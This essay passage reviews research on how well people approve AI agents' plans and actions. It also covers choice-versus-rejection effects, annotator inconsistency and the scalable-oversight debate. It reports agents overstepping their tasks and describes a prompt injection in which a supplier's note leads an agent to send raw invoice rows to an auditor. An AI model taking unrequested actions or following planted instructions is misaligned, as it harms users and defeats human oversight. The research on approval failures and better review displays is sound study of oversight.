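Most of the experiments described so far offered people options that were close in value, so a defender of plan approval could accept the results and still think them irrelevant. On this view, a reviewer doesn't need to rank a hundred acceptable plans, only to refuse the terrible ones, which are much worse than the rest.

A simple model shows the appeal of this asymmetry claim. Suppose that a plan's harm looks like V to a reviewer on average, and that each judgment misses V by a random error with standard deviation σ. The reviewer refuses the plan if the harm seems to exceed a limit T. The chance of approval is then

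P(approve) = Φ((T − V) / σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. A plan exactly at the limit passes half of the time. A plan one standard deviation above the limit passes 16% of the time, and a plan three standard deviations above it passes about 0.1% of the time. A reviewer who is hopeless at marginal cases could therefore be nearly perfect at stopping disasters. But V is the harm the reviewer sees, which may be less than the harm the plan would do.

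People often conflate three ideas when they argue that bad outcomes are recognised more reliably than good ones are ranked. These are that rejecting an outcome is easier than specifying one, that severe harm is easier to see than slight harm, and that people agree more about what is bad than about what is good. The evidence for each idea is different.

### Rejecting and specifying

Bad outcomes may be especially hard to list because there are so many kinds. *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity* (Alves, 2016) reviews evidence that bad things differ from one another more than good things do. In all six studies in which people arranged items on a screen with similar ones close together, they placed the good items closer together than the bad ones. In a set of 40 words, the good ones also appeared together more often than the bad ones on websites and in passages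 from 738 books.

In *Why good is more alike than bad*, Alves, Koch and Unkelbach (2017) argue that bad things are more diverse than good ones because most attributes have one good range between two bad ones. A room, for example, can be too hot or too cold. If an outcome has ten such attributes, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of "too little", "right" and "too much", and all but one contain at least one fault. They offer this diversity as an alternative explanation for why bad information has more impact, which is usually attributed to people reacting to it more strongly.

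Nobody could list 59,048 kinds of failure, but the good outcome can be described briefly as having all ten attributes in range. Knowing which attributes to include is harder. The user of the Outcome Pump would have asked for their mother to be alive if they had thought to mention it. Recognition has an advantage over specification here, because seeing an outcome can remind a person of an attribute they forgot, but only if the presentation shows that attribute.

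People sorted words into "positive" and "negative" faster when the words were positive, so these studies do not show that people are quicker to see that something is bad.

Asking people to reject an option rather than choose one may also affect how well they judge. In *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993), Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine serving on a jury in a custody case. One parent was average in every respect. The other had a high income and a very close relationship with the child, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. Of the people asked which parent should get custody, 64% chose the second. Of those asked which parent should be denied custody, 55% also chose the second. If the two questions were equivalent, these figures would add up to about 100%, but they add up to 119%. Shafir attributed this to people giving more weight to strengths when they choose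 and to weaknesses when they reject.

On that account, asking a reviewer "Should we refuse this plan?" would draw more attention to its faults than asking "Should we go ahead?" But attempts to repeat Shafir's result have had mixed success. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting* lists a failed attempt by the Many Labs 2 project, which found a small effect in the opposite direction. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two of the problems gave results similar to his, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect.

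In *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, Shafir and Cheek (2024) replied that the meaning of the descriptions had changed since the original study. "Average working hours", for example, had seemed neutral for a parent then but now seemed good. They wrote two new versions of the custody problem using details that people had recently rated, and found the effect in both.

| Problem | Chose the option with more strengths and faults | Rejected that option | Total |
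|---|---|---|---|
| Custody, Shafir | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Custody, Chandrashekar and colleagues | 54% | 48% | 102% |
| Custody, first new version by Shafir and Cheek | 71% | 57% | 128% |
| Election candidates, Shafir | 21% | 92% | 113% |
| Election candidates, Chandrashekar and colleagues | 9% | 71% | 80% |

The last row is evidence against the idea that asking people what to reject catches more bad options. When people chose a candidate, 91% avoided the one with serious faults, but when they were asked whom to vote against, only 71% named that candidate. According to the psychologist Douglas Wedell's "accentuation" hypothesis, choosing requires more justification than rejecting, so people give more weight to any difference between the options, good or bad, when choosing. Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for this, and *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection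 better than compatibility* (2024) also supports it.

Simple slips could produce the same pattern. Suppose that a share p of people prefer the mixed option, and that a share e of those asked to reject an option name the one they like by mistake. The shares choosing and rejecting the mixed option then add up to

1 + e(2p − 1).

With p = 9% and e = 25%, the total is 80%, as in the last row. Slips cannot easily explain the new custody result, because about two-thirds of the people asked to deny custody would have had to slip. Shafir's effect therefore seems real in some cases, but it does not reliably make people stricter.

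People may be more consistent when they reject options than when they choose them. Sokolova and Krishna (2016), in *Take It or Leave It*, found this pattern in people's preferences between programmes in the disease problem and attributed it to more deliberate thinking when rejecting.

### Severe and slight harm

The best evidence that people judge consistently when the options differ greatly comes from research on who should receive a kidney transplant. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details in varying order.

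Three of these pairs were lopsided and the other three were close. In one lopsided pair, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the second would gain five years and had none. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of times a person gave their own most common answer, so the lowest possible score was 50%.

| | Lopsided pairs | Close pairs |
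|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | over 99% | 53–72% |
| Stability of each person's answers | 99.0–99.6% | 85.8–87.9% |
| Estimated chance that two answers by one person conflict | 1–2% | 17–20% |

The bottom row is calculated from the averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report. Stability also rose with the strength of a person's preference, with a correlation of 0.43 across the close pairs. The researchers estimated that strength from the weight each person gave to details such as waiting time. People do not seem to have changed their answers out of haste. On one close pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they gave an answer other than their usual one, and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual answer. They almost never used a button that let them go back and change a choice.

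Of the 82 people recruited, 52 answered enough questions to count, and only five of those were fully consistent on all six pairs. The lopsided pairs also differed in who would benefit more, not in whether a choice would be catastrophic. The study therefore supports the idea that people judge clear cases consistently, but it doesn't show that they judge bad outcomes more reliably than good ones.

Moral judgments are less steady when the case is hard. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier research in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their judgment on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) found that judgments of such dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general moral questionnaires, so they are not unusually unstable. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found in six studies with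 719 participants that changing how people were asked could reverse which of two acts they judged more moral.

People may notice that something is bad without noticing how bad it is. Jablonska, Falkowski and Mackiewicz (2022), in *Is good more alike than bad?*, showed 42 people five fictitious politicians, each with scores from −10 to +10 for six qualities such as honesty. The politicians' total scores were −48, −24, 0, +24 and +48. Half of the participants rated how closely each politician resembled an ideal one. They rated the −24 politician clearly below the one with a total of 0 (d = 0.90), but did not reliably distinguish −24 from −48 (d = 0.19). They did distinguish +24 from +48 (d = 0.97).

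The rating scale may partly explain this. The −24 politician already scored close to zero for resemblance to an ideal, which left little room for a lower score. The other half of the participants rated resemblance to a bad politician, and they did not reliably distinguish between the two good politicians or between the two bad ones.

A simple veto only requires people to recognise that both bad politicians are unacceptable. They also need to judge severity when refusing the plan would also do harm. A hospital manager who has to choose between closing a ward and running it with too few nurses cannot reject both options and has to judge which is worse.

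Some laboratory effects also persist when the outcomes differ greatly. People offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, and students rated the best and worst exam scores almost alike when they did not know the range. In the model, V can stay nearly flat while actual harm grows a hundredfold. The claim that severe harm is easy to see therefore holds best when the reviewer can tell what the figures mean.

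### Agreement about what is bad

The idea that people agree more about bad outcomes than good ones has the least direct support. *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others* found that people regard beliefs about bad acts as more objective than beliefs about good ones. They also regard a belief as more objective if they think others share it. But people can be sure a moral question has one right answer and still disagree about what it is.

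The near-unanimous verdicts in the kidney study don't answer the question either, because the researchers designed those pairs to be uncontroversial. Alves's work also suggests that if outcomes can be bad in many ways, two reviewers may refuse the same plan for unrelated reasons, then disagree about the next plan if it has only one of those faults.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

Companies already collect many human judgments of harm to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether these ratings express preferences. They place the ratings on a range from non-attitudes, which carry no information about a person's values, to genuine preferences, which carry the most.

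| Type of response | What lies behind it | Conflicting scores from one annotator | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real opinion | 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment built from whatever stands out at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
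| Measurement artifact | Confusion or a faulty task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of an annotator's consistency. The annotator can rate the same item at different times, rate differently worded versions of it, compare two answers in both orders, or judge several items that involve the same value. None of these tests would reveal that two annotators understand a word differently, because one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "comforting" would both be consistent.

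The researchers applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset of conversations with AI systems. They found 44 cases in which one annotator had given the same reply scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for their inconsistency, the figures do not show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which prompts give people something to have an opinion about, so a careless click when rating a reply to a greeting would count as a non-attitude.

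The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. In three pairs, both prompts asked for essentially the same thing in different words. An annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, but annotators rated the milder one more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases.

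Reversals on cases as clear as sabotaging a reactor were uncommon, but they show that a severe harm can get inconsistent verdicts even when the text describes it. A model that assumes small, normally distributed errors would not account for these occasional large ones.

Annotators who were more consistent than the median also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.19 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also say this filtering shifted average ratings by the same 13 points, but if the filter removed the less consistent half, the overall average would rise by only about half that amount.

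If inconsistent reviewers are also more lenient, adding more reviewers will not cancel out their errors, and a majority vote could lead to false approvals. But strict annotators may look consistent because their scores have no room to vary. For example, an annotator who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and as strict as possible. Filtering out inconsistent annotators would then favour people who object to everything, and lead to false rejections. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model. They also found that age, politics and similar traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a company could not easily screen for it in advance.

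### Checking an answer and producing one

Alignment researchers similarly disagree about whether people can supervise AI systems that are better than them at a task. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who have both led alignment teams at OpenAI, argue that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Leike's examples include formal puzzles, games and consumer products. A buyer can tell which of two phones is better without being able to build either.

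Christiano thinks that the worst outcomes, such as the user's death, are especially easy for a system to rule out. He imagines that human reviewers would have help from AI assistants and might need days to evaluate a decision that a system made in seconds. He thinks the reviewers' abilities need to stay close to the system's but don't have to match them.

Yudkowsky objects that a much more capable system could propose a plan whose consequences no human could work out. A plan that would help and one that would kill everyone might then look equally good. He also doubts that early successes would settle the question, because a system can do well on cases like those in its training and fail on new ones that matter more.

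The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that formal puzzles are a misleading example, since mathematicians define that class of problems by how easy the answers are to check. His counterexample is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. The buyer feels the cold air it blows into the room. But it also pushes indoor air out through the hose, which draws warm air into the house through gaps elsewhere, and the buyer can be pleased with the machine for years without noticing this.

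Much of this dispute is about two different quantities, the harm a plan would actually do and the harm a reviewer sees. Christiano and Leike are more optimistic that people with good tools can keep the two close. Yudkowsky and Wentworth expect the gap to be large where it matters most.

Psychologists can measure how erratic reviewers are, where they set their limits and how wording moves V. They can also plant faults in plans and count how many people find them, with and without help, but somebody has to know what the fault is to score the test. Such experiments cannot show how often a future system would propose a plan with a harm that nobody knew to look for, because that depends on the system and the world.

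People can miss what is morally wrong with an outcome, as well as facts about it. Eli, the forum commenter who sketched a system for showing people plans and outcomes, concedes that its users might choose a future that is morally catastrophic in a way they cannot recognise, even after exploring it in detail. Eli adds that humanity already runs this risk, and suggests favouring reversible plans.

In an invented example, a hospital's AI system proposes 1,000 plans, 20 of which would do severe harm. In 18 of these the harm is obvious, exceeding the manager's limit by three standard deviations of the manager's errors. The other two look harmless. On average, the manager will approve 0.02 of the 18 and both of the others. If the manager's errors were twice as large, about 1.2 of the 18 would be approved, so steadier judgment helps. But even a perfectly steady manager would approve the two plans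 that look harmless.

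## How well do people vet the plans and actions of AI agents?

Researchers have begun to measure how often real people make the same mistake as the fictional manager who lets two harmful plans through. They plant faults in an AI agent's proposals, or wait for the agent to make its own, and count how many the person checking misses. The results depend heavily on whether that person sees a whole plan, a single action or a statement of the action's expected effects.

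A false approval can have several causes. Suppose the hospital's new rota halves the number of nurses at night. The manager may skim past that line, which is a failure of attention. They may read it without knowing that the night nurses also check another ward's drug deliveries, which is a failure of knowledge. Or they may know all this and misjudge how much it matters, which is a failure of evaluation. Framing effects and preference reversals mostly concern evaluation. Studies of how people vet AI agents have mostly measured attention and knowledge.

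### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest experiment on plans. In it, 248 people supervised an AI assistant on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time. It wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of its six plans were flawed.

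Only some participants could edit the plan. Separately, some approved or corrected each action as the assistant worked, while others let it run. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as matching the plan's quality if a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. The ranges in the table cover the groups of participants.

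| Task | Original plan | Trust matched quality | Quality before editing (out of 5) | Quality after editing | Success if nobody intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 11–21% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% |
| Set an alarm | Sound | 80–97% | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% |
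| Book a flight | Sound | 82–90% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 75–85% | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% |

People who could not edit all saw the same plans, so their answers are a direct measure of how many of them trusted each one. On average, about 87% trusted the flawed plans and about 87% trusted the sound ones, so their trust was no indication of whether a plan was good.

The last column complicates this because good plans did not always lead to good results, or flawed plans to bad ones. The credit card plan was flawed, but the assistant usually got the right result anyway, so anyone who expected it to work was usually right. The Japan plan was sound, but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that did not fit the request. Trusting that plan counted as good judgment even though the task nearly always failed.

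The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless someone split the step. Between 80% and 89% of the people who could not edit this plan trusted it. The researchers had explained this limit in a tutorial, so participants had what they needed to spot the problem. They may have forgotten the limit or never checked the plan against it. He and colleagues think the plans were persuasive because they were orderly and covered most of what the task required, and one participant wrote that the plans "look nice".

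Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Some of them repaired the currency plan, which raised its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people who cannot tell which plans need work will also damage some good ones, and editing made all three sound plans worse on average. When the alarm plan ran without further checks, it succeeded 95% of the time in its original form and 75% of the time after people had been able to edit it.

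Checking each action helped with the trip to Japan, where people could see the unsuitable itinerary and ask for another. Among those with the original plan, the share who got the right result rose, but only from 6% to 23%.

People do better when they can check every step of a plan against rules in front of them. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a robot that uses two grippers to carry balls between rooms. A language model wrote some of the plans, and half of those were wrong. Participants judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 plans correctly, or 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. They had all the information they needed, so their mistakes came from missing a step or losing track of where the balls were.

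With an explanation, the average rose to 1.76. This is weaker support for explanations than it seems, because participants gave their verdict after reading an explicit statement of whether the plan was correct and what was wrong with it. In the comparison condition, they gave their verdict before learning the answer. Even with the explanation, 12% of verdicts were wrong.

In another version, participants chose the line where the model should start rewriting its plan, then judged the result. Their accuracy fell to 1.38 and their trust tended to rise, though neither difference was statistically reliable. The rewritten plan came from the same model and could still be wrong. Chen and colleagues suspect that people assumed the revised plan had been corrected and examined it less critically.

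### One dangerous command among dozens

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, sometimes dozens of times in a working day. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Claude Code's maker, Anthropic, describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users accepted 93% of requests at the time.

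Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of how well people vet an agent's actions. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

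Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Testers stopped it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more other requests. People do not forget what a dangerous command looks like over an afternoon, so the decline suggests a loss of attention more than a lack of knowledge. But people who click quickly may also get through more requests, so unless the command appeared at random points, they may account for some of the decline. The approval rate also doesn't distinguish testers who never read the command from any who read it without recognising the danger.

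The company had a commercial interest in showing that people perform badly, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of these requests by default. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The result is still hard to dismiss, because the study was large and its measure was simple.

It is less certain how far the figure applies to ordinary work. The testers were working in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They stood to lose nothing by approving a deletion, and may reasonably have assumed that the organisers had made the environment safe. They also had little reason to slow down over a request that seemed to be part of the set-up. This could have made them less vigilant than developers whose own work is at risk. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful, and developers at work may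 see far more requests than the testers did.

### What a rejection rate shows

Anthropic found that, in ordinary use, people rejected 3% of Claude Code's permission requests but 39% of its plans. The difference suggests that people engage more with plans, since someone who approved them by reflex would not reject so many. It doesn't show that people are much better at vetting plans, because the rates don't measure whether they rejected the right ones.

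Suppose a developer sees 100 plans, of which 20 are bad, and rejects 39. They might have rejected 19 bad plans and 20 good ones, or 8 bad plans and 31 good ones. The second result is about what they would get by rejecting plans at random. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, but the developer approves one bad plan in the first and twelve in the second. A rejection may also mean only that the developer wants something done differently. In the study by He and colleagues, participants also engaged with their plans, and often made them worse.

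A low rejection rate is just as ambiguous, since most permission requests are probably routine and safe. The planted command is much better evidence of careless approval than the 3%, because the researchers knew the right answer was to refuse it.

Other signs suggest that people find the requests a burden. Among Claude Code users, 62% had at some point either switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users had chosen their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

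### What developers say they do

People look more careful in surveys, as one would expect when they describe their own diligence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

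Many said they save their attention for requests that need it. About 77% look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to handle a long series of requests, but it works only if people can tell at a glance that a request is unusual. A dangerous command that resembles the previous forty will not get a closer look. Careful reading is not always enough either. One interviewee described approving an action expecting one thing and seeing the agent do another.

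Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about the code their agents wrote and the actions their agents took. The two need separate checks, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

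Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey cannot show what causes the difference, but it is evidence against the idea that people approve carelessly only because they have never heard what can go wrong.

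### Saying "never" and then saying yes

Someone who is tired of answering requests could decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the person had set, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading the person's private messages or posting publicly that they were travelling.

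One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI model had not already allowed, and these included all seven that went too far. The third group first wrote a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They could choose to allow each kind, be asked each time, or forbid it.

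The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of the actions that went too far, at 40%, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything and 54% in the group with the AI model. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that decided on everything remained statistically significant, but the difference from the group with the AI model did not. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them.

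The rules rarely decided whether an action was allowed, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They then approved most of what the assistant asked for. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 went ahead because the participant had just approved them. When the assistant asked to read private messages, 17 of 23 people agreed, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that was asked about every action. Some of that gap arises because ten people in the rules group had already refused all access to private information, so the assistant asked only the more permissive ones. This cannot explain the rules group's lower overall blocking rate, because that rate includes everything the rules blocked automatically.

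Before the simulated day began, participants also said how an assistant should handle actions much like the ones it later proposed. In 56 cases, a person in the rule-writing group answered "never" and was later asked to approve the matching action. They approved it in 24 of those cases. This resembles a preference reversal, in which people answer a general question one way and a particular request another. But the earlier question asked whether the assistant should act on its own, so some people may have objected more to its acting without permission than to the action itself. They may also have reconsidered once they saw the details.

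This is one of the few results that bear on evaluation. The requests described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount, so anyone who read them knew what they were agreeing to. That also means not every approval was a mistake. A person who agreed to $12 of travel insurance that they hadn't asked for may have thought it was a good idea, especially since no real money or messages were at stake. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so their sense of control didn't reflect how much they had blocked.

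### Showing the consequence

An action can look harmless on its own and still be wrong because of what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it would break the user's instruction.

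The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, 960 in all. Half of the requests were unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

- The **plain prompt** gave a short description of the action.
- The **detailed prompt** added the exact file, recipient and other settings.
- The **full log** also showed the user's original instruction and everything the agent had done, in order of time.
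- The **consequence screen** contained the same facts as the log, but connected them. In the invoice case, it stated that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. It left the volunteer to decide whether this broke the instruction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
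| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with the plain prompt to 32.5% with the log. This fall measures mistakes people made because the plain prompt didn't show them where the file came from. The further fall to 24.2% with the consequence screen would measure how hard it was to find and connect facts already on the page, but it is uncertain. After adjusting for task type and other factors, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Only 20 people used each screen, and the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes no effect.

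When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files.

Volunteers with the fuller screens also refused more legitimate requests, but the consequence screen seems to have improved people's judgment as well as making them more cautious. The bell-curve model used earlier for a manager judging harm gives a rough check. If people with the consequence screen had been only more cautious than people with the plain prompt, and no better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones, they would have had to refuse about 29% of legitimate requests to bring unsafe approvals down to 24.2%, rather than the 14.2% they did refuse.

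The consequence statements in the study were always correct, but in practice software has to find the connection before it can display it. In a separate test, the researchers' monitoring program detected 107 of 120 violations. When such a program misses one, the reviewer sees a screen that looks complete but lacks the crucial connection, much like the students who saw a fault tree with some of its branches missing.

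### Faster and more confident

A better display can also make people more confident in a wrong verdict. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants checked the work of an agent that browsed the web to answer questions or complete tasks.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer.

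The researchers then tried different summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart of its steps did worst, with participants correctly judging only 39% of the agent's wrong answers. A list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions did best, at 65%, though each summary was tested on different tasks. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a sensible sequence of steps and still carry one out badly.

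In the last study, the researchers combined the list of requirements with links to the evidence and compared this display with the agent's ordinary log. Each participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. Correctly identifying a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. Overall accuracy barely changed, with 35 of 48 verdicts correct (72.9%) using the log and 37 of 48 (77.1%) using the new display.

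People did not catch any more errors with the new display. The reported averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct verdicts came from no longer rejecting good answers. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The size of that rise is very uncertain because there were so few people. One possible cause is that the new display put green check marks beside requirements the agent had assessed as met, including some that were not.

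Participants could use the web to check anything, so most of the missed errors were probably failures of attention. Several people checked the arithmetic and the screenshots, where mistakes are easy to confirm, but overlooked an error elsewhere. However, some of the disagreements in the first study were about evaluation and had no single correct answer. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five was "probably good enough". Three people realised that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day, but disagreed about whether to use the average, the highest price or weekend prices only. Others changed what they wanted after seeing part of the result.

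### How common and how visible the faults are

The rates of false approval in these studies range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten.

| What people judged | Share that were bad | Bad ones accepted | Good ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans they could not edit (He and colleagues) | 50% | 87% | 13% |
| A planted command (Anthropic) | One per session | 86% | – |
| Every action in a simulated day (Yan) | 39% | 40% | 6% |
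| Actions with a plain prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 50% | 55% | 8% |
| Actions with a stated consequence (Hossain and colleagues) | 50% | 24% | 14% |
| Finished answers (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 50% | 46% | 0–8% |

The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, and the first row records trust instead of approval. But people who saw a bad request every second or third time had a reason to stay alert that Anthropic's testers lacked. Frequent faults are not enough to keep people alert, though, since half of He and colleagues' plans were flawed and people trusted nearly all of them. How obvious the fault is also seems to matter. "Read your private messages" needs no interpretation, while a plan that puts two transactions in one step looks fine to anyone who isn't thinking about how the software will carry it out.

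Unsafe requests are probably rarer in ordinary work than in most of these experiments, so a cautious screen would lead people to refuse more legitimate requests for each unsafe one they stop. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and that Hossain and colleagues' rates still apply. With the plain prompt, people would approve between five and six unsafe requests and refuse about 83 legitimate ones. With the consequence screen, they would approve between two and three unsafe requests and refuse about 140 legitimate ones. They would therefore refuse about 19 more legitimate requests for each additional unsafe one they stopped. That is worthwhile if the unsafe action would expose a company's customer records, but not if it would misplace a file.

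Only about 5% of the refusals made with the consequence screen would be justified, so reviewers would keep finding that they had delayed their own work unnecessarily. Many would probably learn to approve more readily, and the rate of false approvals would rise again.

In most of these experiments, the researchers also decided in advance what counted as a bad proposal. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had an explicit instruction that the auditor should receive only totals, and those with the consequence screen only had to notice that the file contained something else. A hospital manager deciding whether shorter evening waits are worth having fewer nurses at night has no such instruction to compare the plan with. The manager could understand every line and still give a different verdict if the same rota were described differently.

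## Which approval procedures make judgments more consistent?

A manager who has no written instruction to check a rota against has to work out what matters while reading it. If the way of asking helps to form the verdict, whoever designs the approval form can at least design it carefully. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) makes this argument about surveys that ask people to value things such as clean air. Because the survey helps to build the preference, the paper compares measuring it to architecture rather than archaeology, and proposes a building code for preferences.

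### A building code for preferences

The code divides the construction of a preference into eight stages and lists common faults and remedies for each. One fault is a "myopic" frame, in which a person values one thing without considering what else the money could be spent on. Mentioning the alternatives is not enough to correct it. Payne and Schkade told people they would value five environmental programmes and described all five before asking for any figures. People still offered much more for whichever programme came first. Valuing one programme made them more careful with the next, but it also anchored their later offers. Those who began with preventing oil spills, the programme people valued most, later offered more for the air, bird and salmon programmes than those who began with reintroducing red wolves, which people valued least.

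Payne and colleagues add that the code should depend on the purpose. Survey designers have reason to leave people's usual mistakes uncorrected when the goal is to predict what people will do, but to help people avoid those mistakes when the goal is to help design a policy. Plan approval is closer to the second case.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, set out a method for building values step by step. They doubted that people have a sum of money in mind for a clean lake or a lost life. In one study they cite, people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. The multiples were almost the same in both groups, so the implied dollar values depended on the standard. For a death caused by alcohol, the multiples averaged 0.91 and 0.89,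 which implies a value of $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other.

Their method therefore asks about the parts of a value and leaves the total to arithmetic:

1. Experts say what would happen, and the people affected say why it matters to them. If a spill kills fish, residents might mind the ugly beaches, the loss of genetic diversity or the lost fishing jobs.
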